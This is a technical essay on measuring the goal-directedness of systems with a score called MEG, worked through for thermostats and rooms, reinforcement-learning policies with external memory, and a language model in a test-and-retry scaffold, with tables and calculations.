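The thermostat does the same thing in each case. The exposed score measures how well the device acts on the sensor's reading, and it could not have done better with that reading. The sensor's errors lower the absorbed score. A buyer would also count those errors against the device if they cared only whether the heater comes on in a cold room, and not which component is at fault when it doesn't.

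If the true temperature is also listed beside the reading, the decision has two inputs and the score falls from 0.693 to 0.368. The score falls because the prediction then depends only on the true temperature, and one time in ten the thermostat does the opposite of what that temperature calls for.

The two treatments differ most when the sensor is poor:

| Sensor accuracy | Score with sensor exposed | Share of ceiling | Score with sensor absorbed | Share of ceiling |
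|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 | 100% | 0.693 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.693 | 100% | 0.368 | 53% |
| 75% | 0.693 | 100% | 0.131 | 19% |
| 60% | 0.693 | 100% | 0.020 | 3% |
| 51% | 0.693 | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

When the sensor is exposed, a thermostat that follows a nearly useless reading gets the maximum score, because following the reading is still slightly better than ignoring it. At 50% accuracy the reading carries no information, so both actions have the same expected utility and the score is zero.

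Exposing a sensor does not always keep its errors from lowering the score. McCarthy's draft article *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a window sill in a cold draught will "think" the entire room is cold and overheat the bed. Suppose our thermostat hangs in such a draught, in a room that is hot 90% of the time. The sensor always reads "cold" when the room is cold, but the draught also makes it read "cold" a fifth of the time when the room is hot.

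Out of 100 occasions, the sensor now reads "cold" on 28, and the room is cold on only 10 of those. A device that has only the reading should therefore leave the heater off after "cold", but the thermostat turns it on. No value of β fits this behaviour well, because the prediction has to favour "off" after both readings. The best fit, with β at about 2.5, gives an exposed score of 0.325, or 47% of the ceiling. With the sensor absorbed, the heater matches the temperature 82% of the time and the score is 0.222, or 32% of the ceiling.

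So the exposed score doesn't penalize errors that the device could not have corrected from its inputs, but it does penalize acting on "cold" readings from a sensor when those readings are usually wrong. The expected utilities depend on how often rooms are cold and how often the sensor errs, so the device is scored as if it had both rates, even though a simple thermostat stores neither.

### The room

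Most descriptions of a thermostat leave the room outside it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the room the thermostat's "proximate environment", meaning the surroundings it is meant to act on. Flint (2020), in the essay *The ground of optimization*, prefers to treat an optimizer and what it optimizes as one system. Either boundary is easy to draw for MEG. The calculations from here on treat the sensor as part of the thermostat, so the thermostat's input is the true temperature and the heater matches it 90% of the time.

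In a leaky room, a matching action brings comfort 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With the room as environment, the score is still 0.368. The leak reduces the difference in expected utility between the two actions from 1 to 0.6, but this only rescales the utility, and the best-fitting β rises to compensate. The model predicts a matching action 90% of the time when β times this difference equals ln 9, or 2.197. The best-fitting β is therefore 2.2 in a perfect room, 3.7 in this one, and 22 in a room where the chances of comfort are 55% and 45%. The score is the same in all three rooms because the prediction is the same.

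This stops working only when control is zero, meaning comfort is equally likely after either action. The difference is then zero, so no β can make the prediction favour one action over the other, and the score drops from 0.368 to 0 in a single step.

McCarthy considered a thermostat that controls nothing because someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, since this would help whoever repairs it. Its MEG score is 0. This is compatible with McCarthy's view, because he was ascribing knowledge, while MEG measures the pursuit of an outcome that an agent's decisions can affect.

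The sudden drop is a problem for anyone estimating the probabilities from trials. If comfort has a 50% chance whatever the heater does, an analyst who tries 1,000 matching actions and 1,000 wrong ones might find comfort after 503 of the first and 496 of the second. These frequencies imply a tiny amount of control and give a score of 0.368, when the true score is 0. At the common threshold of two standard errors, it takes about 200 trials of each action to distinguish chances of 55% and 45% from no control, and about two million to distinguish 50.05% and 49.95%. A narrow-line score therefore needs separate evidence that the system has any influence.

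The wide line promotes the room's next temperature, recorded as comfortable or uncomfortable, to a decision variable. The temperature can't be absorbed, because that would average away the outcome. The heater's state is the other decision variable, so the ceiling is 1.386. In the random baseline, both are coin flips. In the actual system, comfort occurs 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The short form, with *p* = 0.74 and *q* = 0.5, gives a score of 0.120, or 9% of the ceiling. If the 80% and 20% chances are changed to 55% and 45%, comfort occurs 54% of the time and the score is 0.003.

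| Chance of comfort after a matching / wrong action | Room as environment | Share of ceiling | Next temperature promoted | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.368 | 53% | 0.368 | 27% |
| 80% / 20% | 0.368 | 53% | 0.120 | 9% |
| 55% / 45% | 0.368 | 53% | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

With the narrow line, the score measures how consistently the thermostat does what would help, however little it helps. Moving to the wide line makes it measure how consistently the room ends up comfortable, whatever the cause.

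Two thermostats can score the same on the wide line but differently on the narrow line. The first thermostat's action matches the temperature only 60% of the time, but its room is always comfortable after a matching action and never after a wrong one. The second matches 90% of the time, but its room is so leaky that a matching action brings comfort 62.5% of the time and a wrong one 37.5%. Both rooms are comfortable 60% of the time, so both systems score 0.020 on the wide line. On the narrow line, the first scores 0.020 and the second 0.368.

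Which of these matters depends on what the analyst wants to find out. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether one of the two thermostats had a mistaken belief about the temperature. Neither did; a valve had stuck, so hot water kept flowing after a controller had signalled for it to stop. If a valve sticks open on 40% of occasions, a matching action brings comfort 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%, averaged over cold and hot rooms. The scores are again 0.368 for the narrow line and 0.120 for the wide line. The low wide-line score matches the family's discomfort, but the narrow-line score is more useful to the plumber because it shows no deterioration in the thermostat.

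### A mild climate

So far the thermostat has scored no higher on the wide line than on the narrow one, but in a mild climate it scores much higher. Suppose the weather keeps the room comfortable whatever the heater does. On the narrow line the score is 0, because the decision has no influence on comfort. On the wide line, comfort occurs 100% of the time, compared with 50% in the random baseline, so the score is ln 2 = 0.693, half the ceiling. This is higher than the wide-line score in any of the leaky rooms, even though the thermostat is now irrelevant.

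This happens because the next temperature, which is all the goal depends on, is now one of the system's own decision variables. The most random way to reach a given level of comfort is therefore to flip a coin for the heater and set the next temperature directly. The prediction for the heater is then the same as in the random baseline, so the heater contributes nothing to the score. The score would still be 0.693 if the heater switched at random.

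One can work out what remains. Let the next temperature *T* have *k* possible values, with actual frequencies *p*(*t*), and let the analyst search over every utility function of *T*. Each utility function predicts some set of frequencies *r*(*t*), proportional to exp(β × utility), which are the same in every starting situation. By choosing the utilities suitably, the analyst can make *r* equal to *p*, or as close to it as desired if some values never occur. By Gibbs' inequality, no other *r* predicts better. The score is therefore

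$$\mathrm{MEG}_T=\ln k+\sum_t p(t)\ln p(t)=\ln k-H(T)$$

where *H*(*T*) is the entropy of the next temperature. The right-hand side does not mention the thermostat, the heater or the starting temperature. It measures only how little the room's temperature varies, so any constant looks like a goal.

Under the formula, finer measurement also inflates the score. If the analyst records the temperature in 20 steps and it always stays on the same one, *H*(*T*) is 0 and the score is ln 20 = 2.996. The ceiling is now ln 2 + ln 20 = 3.689, so the score rises from 50% to 81% of the ceiling. With 100 steps, the score would be 4.605, or 87% of the ceiling. These scores require a goal as exact as the measurement. With 20 steps, the goal of staying on that particular step scores 2.996, but if comfort covers four of the steps, the goal of comfort scores only ln 5 = 1.609. With the narrow line, the score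 is 0 however finely the analyst records the temperature.

MacDermott and colleagues' warning about scoring a system against its own actions applies here, although the "policy" is now partly the physics of a room. The definition allows this because any variable can be a candidate decision.

Dennett discussed a similar problem using the lectern in his lecture room. We could correctly predict that the lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. He rejected this because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its desires to fit. The same objection applies to the comfortable room. Its score of 0.693 measures the improvement over a coin flip, but someone who knows the climate already predicts comfort with certainty, so supposing that the room has a goal does not improve the prediction.

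The mistake grows with time. If the analyst scores the room every hour for a day, the evidence adds up to 24 × 0.693 = 16.6 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 16.8 million to one in favour of a goal. All of this is evidence against the hypothesis that the temperature is random, which was never plausible.

The definition of an optimizing system in Flint's essay offers a way to keep the wide line without counting every constant as a goal. Such a system moves towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, though only weakly. If mild air brings a cold or hot room back to comfort, the room and the air together resemble the ball in the valley. A sealed room that starts out comfortable and stays that way doesn't meet the definition, because a burst of heat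 would leave it hot. Both rooms score 0.693 on the wide line, since MEG is calculated from the system's normal behaviour, without testing whether it recovers from a disturbance.

Another remedy is to promote a variable between the thermostat and the target and leave the target outside. Suppose the fault in the 80% room lies in a valve, which takes the position the thermostat's switch commands 80% of the time and the opposite position otherwise. Comfort now depends on whether the valve's position suits the true temperature. The analyst promotes the valve's position, with the switch as its only input. As with the scout and the runner, the best prediction gives both parts the same reliability, here 85%, halfway between the thermostat's 90% and the valve's 80%. The score is 1.7 ln 0.85 + 0.3 ln 0.15 + 1.386 = 0.541, or 39% of the ceiling. In the mild climate this score is zero, because neither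 the switch nor the valve can affect comfort.

A goal can be empty even when its target is outside the system. Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. Suppose the thermostat has 20 possible settings and the room always takes the temperature of the setting. Even with the room as environment, the goal of 20° makes that setting the only optimal choice, so the broken thermostat gets the maximum score, 2.996. Because the target always matches the thermostat's setting, the analyst has in effect counted it as one of the system's choices again.

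In the original example, the comfort goal is harder to satisfy by accident because it requires different actions in cold and hot rooms. A heater stuck on would take the right action half the time and would score zero for comfort.

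## A reinforcement-learning policy and its memory

Unlike a thermostat, which only has to respond to the current temperature, some systems have to act on something they can no longer observe. They need a memory, and an analyst has to decide whether it is part of the agent or the environment. This is harder than deciding where a sensor belongs, because the system itself may have determined what the memory holds.

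In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A task is partially observable if the latest observation leaves out something that matters for the next action. In such tasks, a memoryless policy, which uses only the latest observation, can do far worse than one that uses the whole history.

### Two designs for an external memory

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, illustrate the problem with a cart that drives from an unloading place to a loading place and back. The cart earns a reward when it returns with a load, but it can't observe whether it is loaded. Halfway along the track, it therefore observes the same thing in both directions.

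One bit of memory solves this. The policy sets the bit at the unloading place and drives right while the bit is set. At the loading place, it clears the bit and drives left. The bit is outside the learning program, which receives it as part of each observation and changes it by acting. Peshkin and colleagues compare this to tying a string around a finger, so that a person who has forgotten the errand can still act correctly on seeing the string.

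One way to build such a memory is to add separate memory-setting actions, *L* of them for *L* bits. Changing a bit then takes up a step in which the cart could have moved. Another way is to combine every ordinary action with every possible setting of the memory, which multiplies the number of actions by 2<sup>*L*</sup> but lets the cart move and write to memory in the same step. Designers usually choose separate actions because they keep the number of actions small.

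This choice affects the upper bound on a MEG score. A cart with two moves and eight bits of memory has 10 options per step under the first design and 512 under the second, so the upper bounds per step are 2.303 nats and 6.238 nats, respectively.

*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the combined design. A *memory-augmented environment* consists of the original task and an external memory. The memory has a set of possible contents, a set of writing actions, a rule for how the contents change, and a starting state. At each step the policy receives an observation *o* and the memory's contents *m*, and chooses an ordinary action *a* and a writing action *w*. The best memoryless policy for the augmented task is at least as good as the best one for the original, because a policy can ignore the memory. If the memory can hold enough, the best memoryless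 policy for the augmented task is as good as any policy that uses the full history.

The example is a small grid with a cookie, a button and an invisible force. While the force is on, an agent that tries to move up moves down 90% of the time. Pressing the button turns the force off, so the best plan is to press it and then go to the cookie. This requires one bit of memory to record that the force is off. Standard learning algorithms did not reliably learn to use this bit. If the policy writes "off" before pressing the button, its situation looks promising even though the force is still on, and this makes learning unstable. A memory that could store only observations that had occurred gave better results.

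### A model can supply a clock by accident

The cart seems a natural example of what happens when an analyst forgets to include the memory. Suppose there are three locations (unloading, middle and loading) and the cart has four moves, just enough for the round trip. Only one of the 16 possible sequences succeeds: right, right, left, left. A cart that always succeeds scores ln 16 = 2.773 when every decision has the full history as input.

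If the analyst leaves out the bit and lists only the cart's location as an input, the score is still 2.773, because MEG treats each move as a separate decision variable with its own policy. The prediction can therefore depend on the move number, which the cart may not have access to. For example, it can be "right" for the second move and "left" for the fourth, even though the cart is in the middle both times.

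A truly memoryless cart has to use the same rule on both visits to the middle. If it goes right there with probability *p*, its probability of success is at most *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 1/4. Game theorists call a player *absentminded* if it can't tell whether it has been in the same situation before. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, note that such a player may need to randomise to do as well as possible, as this cart would. MEG's definition can't require two decisions to follow the same rule.

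The omission does no harm here because the cart needs to remember the same thing on every run. Testing the treatment of memory requires a task where what the cart must remember varies between runs.

### The recall task

A policy sees a cue, "left" or "right", with equal probability. It writes one bit. Later it has to move to the side that the cue indicated, but by then it can see only the bit. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. (Toro Icarte and colleagues use the name "recall task" for a different problem, in which a policy must perform three actions in order.)

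The causal graph runs from the cue to the bit, from the bit to the move, and from the cue and the move to the outcome. There are five ways to model it:

- The analyst leaves the memory out, so the move has no inputs.
- Absorbing the memory makes the cue the input to the move.
- Exposing it makes the bit the input to the move and treats the writing as part of the environment.
- Scoring the writer alone makes the bit the only decision and treats the later move as part of the environment.
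- Promoting the memory makes both the bit and the move decisions.

The table gives the score under each treatment. A writing error is storing the wrong bit, and a reading error is moving to the side opposite the one the bit indicates.

| Policy | Left out | Absorbed | Exposed | Writer alone | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 10% writing errors | 0 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.989 |
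| 10% reading errors | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.989 |
| 10% of each | 0 | 0.222 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.736 |

The absorbed score depends only on how often the policy succeeds, so it is the same for writing errors as for reading errors. The exposed score falls with reading errors but not with writing errors, just as a noisy sensor didn't lower the thermostat's exposed score. An exposed score of 0.693 with an absorbed score of 0.368 therefore means that the fault is in the writing, while a score of 0.368 for both means that it is in the reading.

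The promoted score can't locate the error, because it gives 0.989 in either case.

### Leaving out a needed input

The scores in the first column are zero because the graph is wrong. It gives the move no input, which implies that the move is independent of the cue, so going left and going right each succeed half the time and no goal can favour either side. But the perfect policy succeeds every time, which would be impossible if the graph were right. An analyst can catch this mistake by comparing the implied success rate with the actual one.

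A missing input can also reverse the ranking of two policies, which is worse than producing a score of zero. Suppose the cue is "left" 70% of the time. In the model without memory, going left has an expected utility of 0.7 and going right 0.3. A policy that ignores the cue and always goes left is optimal in this model, so it scores 0.693. The perfect policy goes left only 70% of the time and scores 0.082. If the analyst absorbs the memory instead, the perfect policy scores 0.693 and the always-left policy scores 0.082.

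The missing input may also be something that carries no information about the goal. Suppose the policy draws a random digit at the start of each run. If the digit is even, it writes the bit normally and later follows it. If the digit is odd, it writes the opposite bit and later does the opposite of what the bit indicates. The policy always succeeds. If the analyst promotes the memory to a decision but leaves out the digit, the bit looks random given the cue and the move looks random given the bit, so the score is 0. Listing the digit as an input to both decisions raises the score to 1.386. The random digit in the earlier mouse example didn't affect the score, but this one does because the policy needs it to decode the bit.

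It isn't always obvious what a system uses as memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study environments that serve as memory even though the program has no actions for writing to memory. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that another observation occurred earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows that the page was once unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about what the program will observe next.

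In the experiments, programs learned to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid, with or without a visible path on the floor. A simple program with 16 adjustable weights per action did better with the shortest path visible than one with 64 weights did without it. In another experiment, the program's own movements left a fading trail, but it got no reward for leaving or following one. At 256 weights per action, there was significant evidence that the trail replaced some internal memory.

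They compare performance in the original environment with performance in a copy where the artifacts no longer reveal the past. An analyst looking for missing inputs can run a similar test by scrambling a candidate and checking whether the system does worse. Scrambling the bit in the recall task cuts the perfect policy's success rate from 100% to 50%, so the bit belongs in the model. If scrambling makes no difference, the system may still have a second copy of the information.

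Artifacts also blur the difference between exposing and promoting. Suppose that, instead of writing a bit, a robot steps to the left or right of a post when it sees the cue, and later sees only its own footprint. An analyst would naturally count both the step and the later move as the robot's decisions, because both move its body. The perfect robot then scores 1.386, although the footprint is part of the environment and the analyst has not promoted any memory. The robot would score 0.693 if it stored the same information on a chip that the analyst treated as part of the environment.

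### Where 0.989 comes from

When the analyst promotes the memory, the goal-based prediction has to cover both the writing and the reading. Let the predicted writer be correct with probability *a* and the predicted reader follow the bit with probability *b*. The pair succeeds if both do the right thing or both do the wrong thing, because two errors cancel. It is convenient to measure reliability on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, with *x* = 2*a* − 1 and *y* = 2*b* − 1. The success rate is then

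$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)=\tfrac12(1+xy)$$

so fixing the success rate fixes the product *xy*. The maximum-entropy method looks for the most random pair with that product. The entropy of a two-way choice with reliability *x* is

$$H(x)=\ln 2-\sum_{k\ge 1}\frac{x^{2k}}{2k(2k-1)}$$

For a fixed product *xy*, the sum *x*<sup>2*k*</sup> + *y*<sup>2*k*</sup> is smallest when *x* and *y* are equal in size, for every *k*. Equal reliability therefore minimizes every term subtracted from the total entropy. Treating the two cues differently also lowers the entropy. So in the prediction, the writer and the reader are each correct with probability *a*.

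The rest of the calculation is the same as for the scout and the runner. With 10% writing errors, the writer is right 90% of the time and the reader 100%, so the best fit is *a* = 0.95 and the score is 0.989. With 10% reading errors instead, the percentages swap and the score stays the same.

The promoted score is 0.072 nats below the sum of the exposed score and the writer's own score (0.693 + 0.368 = 1.061), because the prediction uses one level of reliability for two parts whose reliability differs. If both parts make errors 10% of the time, the prediction fits both exactly, and the promoted score equals the sum, 0.736.

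The prediction also puts the success rate slightly too high. Two parts that are each 95% reliable succeed together 90.5% of the time, while the real system succeeds 90% of the time. This can't happen in a fully observed task, where MacDermott and colleagues show that accuracy stops improving exactly when the predicted average utility matches the system's. Their proof that each level of utility has a single most random policy also applies only to fully observed tasks. This task has two such policies at every level above chance, one using the ordinary code and one using the reverse code, as in the scout and runner example.

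### Credit for coordination

The perfect policy's score doubles when the analyst promotes the memory, although the policy succeeds no more often. The extra 0.693 nats depend on the reader being unable to see the cue. If the cue stays visible until the move, the bit is redundant, like the scout's squeak when the runner can see the cheese, and the perfect policy's promoted score falls from 1.386 to 0.693. For a policy that writes the wrong bit 10% of the time and follows the bit even though it could look at the cue, the score falls from 0.989 to 0.368.

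So the extra credit is for coordination through a narrow channel. Consider an observer who doesn't know which of the two codes a perfect policy would use and considers both equally likely. The first run gives this observer 0.693 nats of evidence for the goal over random choice, the same as when the analyst absorbs the memory. That run also reveals the code, so every later run adds the full 1.386 nats. The extra credit is therefore evidence that the writer and the reader keep using the same code from one run to the next.

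This credit also depends on whether the memory keeps its contents without being rewritten. If it does, the policy needs to write only once between the cue and the move, so the promoted score is 1.386 however long the delay. But Toro Icarte and colleagues' binary memory takes a new value at every step, so the policy has to keep copying the old value to preserve it. If the policy writes the bit at ten successive steps and then moves, it makes 11 decisions, each exactly predictable from the goal, and the promoted score is 7.625. The absorbed score is 0.693 in both cases.

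In game theory, a player has *imperfect recall* if it has forgotten something it once knew. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that one such player can represent a team whose members share a goal but can't communicate freely. Promoting the memory treats the recall policy as this kind of player, since it knows the cue when it writes and has forgotten it when it moves. The team's two members are the writer and the reader.

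This comparison also shows why promoted scores are hard to compute. If the reader moves at random, the writer's choice makes no difference, and if the writer is random, following the bit is no better than ignoring it. Neither can improve on random choice by changing alone, although together they could succeed every time. With a single decision, the prediction favours the goal as soon as the rationality parameter β rises above zero, but with a writer and a reader it stays random until β passes 2. A program that starts from the random baseline and searches for the best prediction by small improvements would never leave that baseline, and would report a score of 0 for the perfect policy.

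Even finding the best strategy is hard in larger problems. Tewolde and colleagues explain that maximising utility under imperfect recall is equivalent to maximising a polynomial in the probabilities of the player's actions. This is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and a leading commercial solver could solve only tiny examples. They therefore look for strategies that no single small change would improve. On 61 test problems, a family of algorithms called regret matching usually found these much faster than gradient descent. The random writer and reader already satisfy this condition, so even a fast algorithm can settle on a prediction that earns nothing.

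Soft value iteration, the shortcut that works for fully observed tasks, isn't safe here either. It assumes the current state contains everything relevant about the past, but the contents of a memory may leave some of that out. Toro Icarte and colleagues show how a standard learning algorithm fails under this assumption in their own recall task, where the policy has to perform actions 1, 2 and 3 in order and can store its latest action. If the policy begins with action 2 and stores that, it can no longer succeed. But the memory now looks the same as it does after a correct second action, so the algorithm assigns the mistake a higher value than the correct first action. In their experiment, the algorithm kept switching between a perfect policy and one that never earned a reward.

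### Where recent systems draw the line

Designers of agents based on language models now draw the line between agent and environment in different places. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context, so many agents also have an external store of notes.

*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to perform the task and to store, update, delete and retrieve notes, all with one final reward. *Memory as Action* (2025) does the same for edits to the model's context. These designs correspond to promoting the memory. The training in *Agentic Memory* also reproduces the condition that made coordination matter in the recall task. The model first sees useful information in a casual conversation, and then the researchers clear its context but keep the store. It has to answer a later question using only what it saved. If the context were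 not cleared, the model could answer from the old conversation, and its notes would be as redundant as a bit written by a policy that can still see the cue.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, draw the line the other way. A small controller decides when to retrieve notes, how many to retrieve, and when to merge or delete them, while the language model stays fixed and counts as part of the controller's environment. This is like scoring the writer alone, except that the controller mainly manages retrieval. In the recall task, scoring the writer alone gives it the full 0.693 even when the reader makes mistakes, because the writer can't correct them.

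The two halves can also be trained separately. In Yan, Yang and colleagues' *Memory-R1* (2025), one model, the manager, maintains the store and another answers questions from it, and both are rewarded for correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, a user mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained manager took the second statement as a contradiction and deleted Buddy, while the trained manager updated the note to include both dogs. After the deletion, a model that answers "one dog" is reading its notes correctly, so the error would lower the whole system's absorbed score but not the answering model's exposed score.

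Training the answering model helped more when the manager was better. It raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 10.10 points with a small manager and by 19.72 points with a stronger one. The success rate in the recall task follows the same pattern because it depends on the product of the writer's and reader's reliabilities. Improving the reader from 60% to 90% raises the success rate by 12 percentage points if the writer is 70% reliable, and by 27 points if the writer is 95% reliable.

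*AgentMem* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot run by two models with an unusually clear channel between them. The first model keeps selected images, facts and a list of past instructions. It sends a short command, optionally with a point marked on the current image, to the second model, which controls the arm and receives no history. If the robot has watched someone restack several identical boxes, only the first model can identify which box holds the parts the robot needs, and it can mark that box on the image. Hu and colleagues found that pointing helped much more when the first model had a lasting memory, and that memory helped more when the model could point.

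These results show that the halves of such systems depend on each other, but not whether they form one agent. An analyst could score the arm's controller with the command exposed and get a high score if the controller follows commands well, even when the commands are wrong. Promoting the commands would also give credit for the coordination, provided the controller could not work out the right target from the current image.

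### Memory that the policy does not need

In a fully observed task, promoting the memory leaves the score unchanged. If a lamp lit up whenever the cart was loaded, the cart's memory bit would be redundant, and the cart that always succeeds would score 2.773 whether or not the bit was treated as a decision. This follows from the earlier result that promoting a variable adds nothing to the score if later decisions already have all the information it could provide.

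Adding memory still raises the ceiling. The mouse that can see the cheese and always goes to it scores 0.693 nats, which is 100% of the ceiling. If we add eight bits of memory it doesn't need and combine them with its single move, the decision has 2 × 256 = 512 options and a ceiling of 6.238 nats. The score is still 0.693 nats, but this is only 11% of the new ceiling. Comparing two policies by their share of the ceiling would therefore penalise the one with more spare memory, even if they behaved identically.

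With Peshkin and colleagues' other design, the same eight bits raise the score. The mouse has ten options for its single decision: two moves and eight memory-setting actions. Only one of the ten leads to cheese, so always choosing it scores ln 10 = 2.303, the maximum possible. The mouse would lose its only chance of cheese by changing a memory bit, so never doing so is evidence that it wants the cheese. In the combined design, changing the bits doesn't affect its chance of cheese, so leaving them alone is no evidence either way.

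Spare memory can also inflate the score in the combined design if the analyst allows the memory's contents as targets. If the mouse always leaves all eight bits at zero, a utility function that rewards both getting the cheese and having eight zeros predicts the whole decision exactly. The score rises by 8 ln 2 = 5.545 nats to 6.238, which is again 100% of the ceiling. Any other fixed pattern of bits would add the same amount, while random bits would add nothing. The added score measures how constant the memory is, just as the thermostat's wide-line score measured how constant the room was.

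## A language model with a retry loop and tools

A language model takes in text and produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, the ordinary software that prompts it, runs its tools, tests its output and calls it again. A store of notes is one part of the scaffold, and the other parts raise the same question about where the system ends.

Developers also call a scaffold a harness. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, list what a harness controls: how the model sees its tools, what stays in its context, how it receives errors, and when the agent retries or stops. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, offers the untested intuition that success rises steeply once a model has a loop and a few basic tools, and that further additions mostly improve safety and convenience.

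The same model can run in many scaffolds without changes to its weights, so it makes sense to describe it alone, as the component that answers each call. It makes just as much sense to describe the model and scaffold together, because users see only their combined output.

### Three tries at one question

Suppose a model has to pick one of four answers to a question, and it picks the right one 60% of the time. The scaffold tests each answer without error and submits it if it passes. Otherwise it calls the model again with the question and the rejected answers, up to three calls in all. If the third answer fails too, the scaffold submits it anyway. The model's chance of being right stays at 60% on every try, so all three tries fail 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, and the model and scaffold together succeed 93.6% of the time.

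The question settles which answer is right, so the short form for tasks that succeed or fail applies as long as the question is an input. For one call scored alone, random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and the score is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.25}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.75}=0.525-0.251=0.274$$

The analyst can also count all three calls as decisions and leave the loop in the environment. The random baseline then keeps the tests and the retries, and a random guesser with three tries succeeds 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or 57.8%, of the time. The score is

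$$0.936\ln\frac{0.936}{0.578}+0.064\ln\frac{0.064}{0.422}=0.451-0.121=0.330$$

If the analyst absorbs the loop, the only decision is the final submission. A random submission is right 25% of the time, so the score is

$$0.936\ln\frac{0.936}{0.25}+0.064\ln\frac{0.064}{0.75}=1.236-0.158=1.078$$

The last two calculations use the same success rate. They differ only in whether random choice gets the benefit of the loop.

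Three calls score only slightly more than one because the most random policy with a 93.6% success rate predicts the real model's behavior poorly. That policy is right only 40% of the time on its first try, since it has two more tries. It is right 51% of the time after one failure and 78% after two, while the real model is right 60% of the time on every try. The first call therefore contributes only 0.197 nats, compared with 0.274 when the analyst scores it alone.

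The calculation has three decision variables even when the first answer passes and the scaffold makes no more calls. The unused calls count as free choices that have no effect and add nothing to the score.

Dropping the missing calls would break the measure. A policy that succeeded early would lose the entropy of its remaining choices, so maximising entropy would favour policies that fail for longer. Random guessing would no longer be among the predictions, and a random guesser would score −0.348. In MacDermott and colleagues' definition, every decision variable has a fixed list of options, so no score can be negative.

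### A random guesser in the same loop

Now replace the model with a program that guesses at random. One call scores 0, and so do three calls with the loop in the environment, because the guesser is the random baseline. With the loop absorbed, the system succeeds 57.8% of the time and scores

$$0.578\ln\frac{0.578}{0.25}+0.422\ln\frac{0.422}{0.75}=0.485-0.243=0.242$$

| What counts as the system's choices | Success by chance | Ceiling | Score with the model | Score with the guesser |
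|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 25% | 1.386 | 0.274 | 0 |
| Three calls, loop in the environment | 57.8% | 4.159 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Final submission, loop absorbed | 25% | 1.386 | 1.078 | 0.242 |

All the goal-directedness of the guessing system comes from the test-and-retry code. We can check this by scoring the code alone and treating the guesser as part of the environment. The code decides whether to accept the first answer and, if it rejects that, whether to accept the second. The only optimal policy is to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so each decision the code reaches adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to its score. It always reaches the first decision and reaches the second 75% of the time, so it scores 1.75 × 0.693 = 1.213. With the 60% model in place of the guesser, the code scores only 0.970, because it has fewer wrong answers to reject.

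More tries can also make up for a lack of knowledge. With ten tries, the guesser succeeds 94.4% of the time and its absorbed score is 1.108, higher than the model's score with three tries. An analyst who sees only the final submissions cannot tell which component produced the success.

A result in complexity theory supports giving some credit to the loop. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) considers a model that can answer only whether a direct link joins two points in a network. A scaffold that keeps a list of visited points and queries the model repeatedly can work out whether any route joins two distant points. If a widely believed conjecture holds, no transformer of fixed depth and manageable size can solve that problem for every network in one pass, even with a short stretch of written reasoning.

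They found a similar gap in practice. A model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems when a scaffold called it 85 times and combined its answers. A model of the same size, trained on transcripts of those runs to do the work in a single pass, levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. The loop therefore supplied an ability that the smaller model could not learn but the larger one could.

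### Real tests and real retries

A model's failures are often not independent from one try to the next, as the worked example assumes they are. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding models eight separate attempts at each of 280 chains of programming requests. Depending on the model, the average attempt completed 39 to 67% of the chains. If failures were independent, even a model at 39% would complete 98% of the chains at least once in eight attempts. The models actually completed 60 to 84% of the chains at least once, and 19 chains were never completed by any model.

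Suppose failures are clustered, so that the model always answers 60% of questions correctly and repeats the same wrong answer on each of the others. Retrying never helps, so the system succeeds 60% of the time. One call still scores 0.274, as does the final submission. The three-call score is only 0.001, because random guessing does almost as well in the same loop.

Feedback can also make retries work better than independent tries. *CIPHER* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that sends failed code to an editor for repair. On one benchmark, 59.7% of steps ran on the first attempt, and at least 99% ran by the second retry. Independent tries with the same first-attempt success rate would have reached about 93%. These figures count code that runs, whether or not its results are correct.

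The three-call score can detect a model's use of feedback. A guesser that knows nothing about the question but never repeats a rejected answer succeeds 75% of the time in three tries. It scores 0 with one call but 0.064 with three, because avoiding rejected answers helps it succeed. The absorbed score rises from 0.242 to 0.549, but it combines the guesser's contribution with the loop's.

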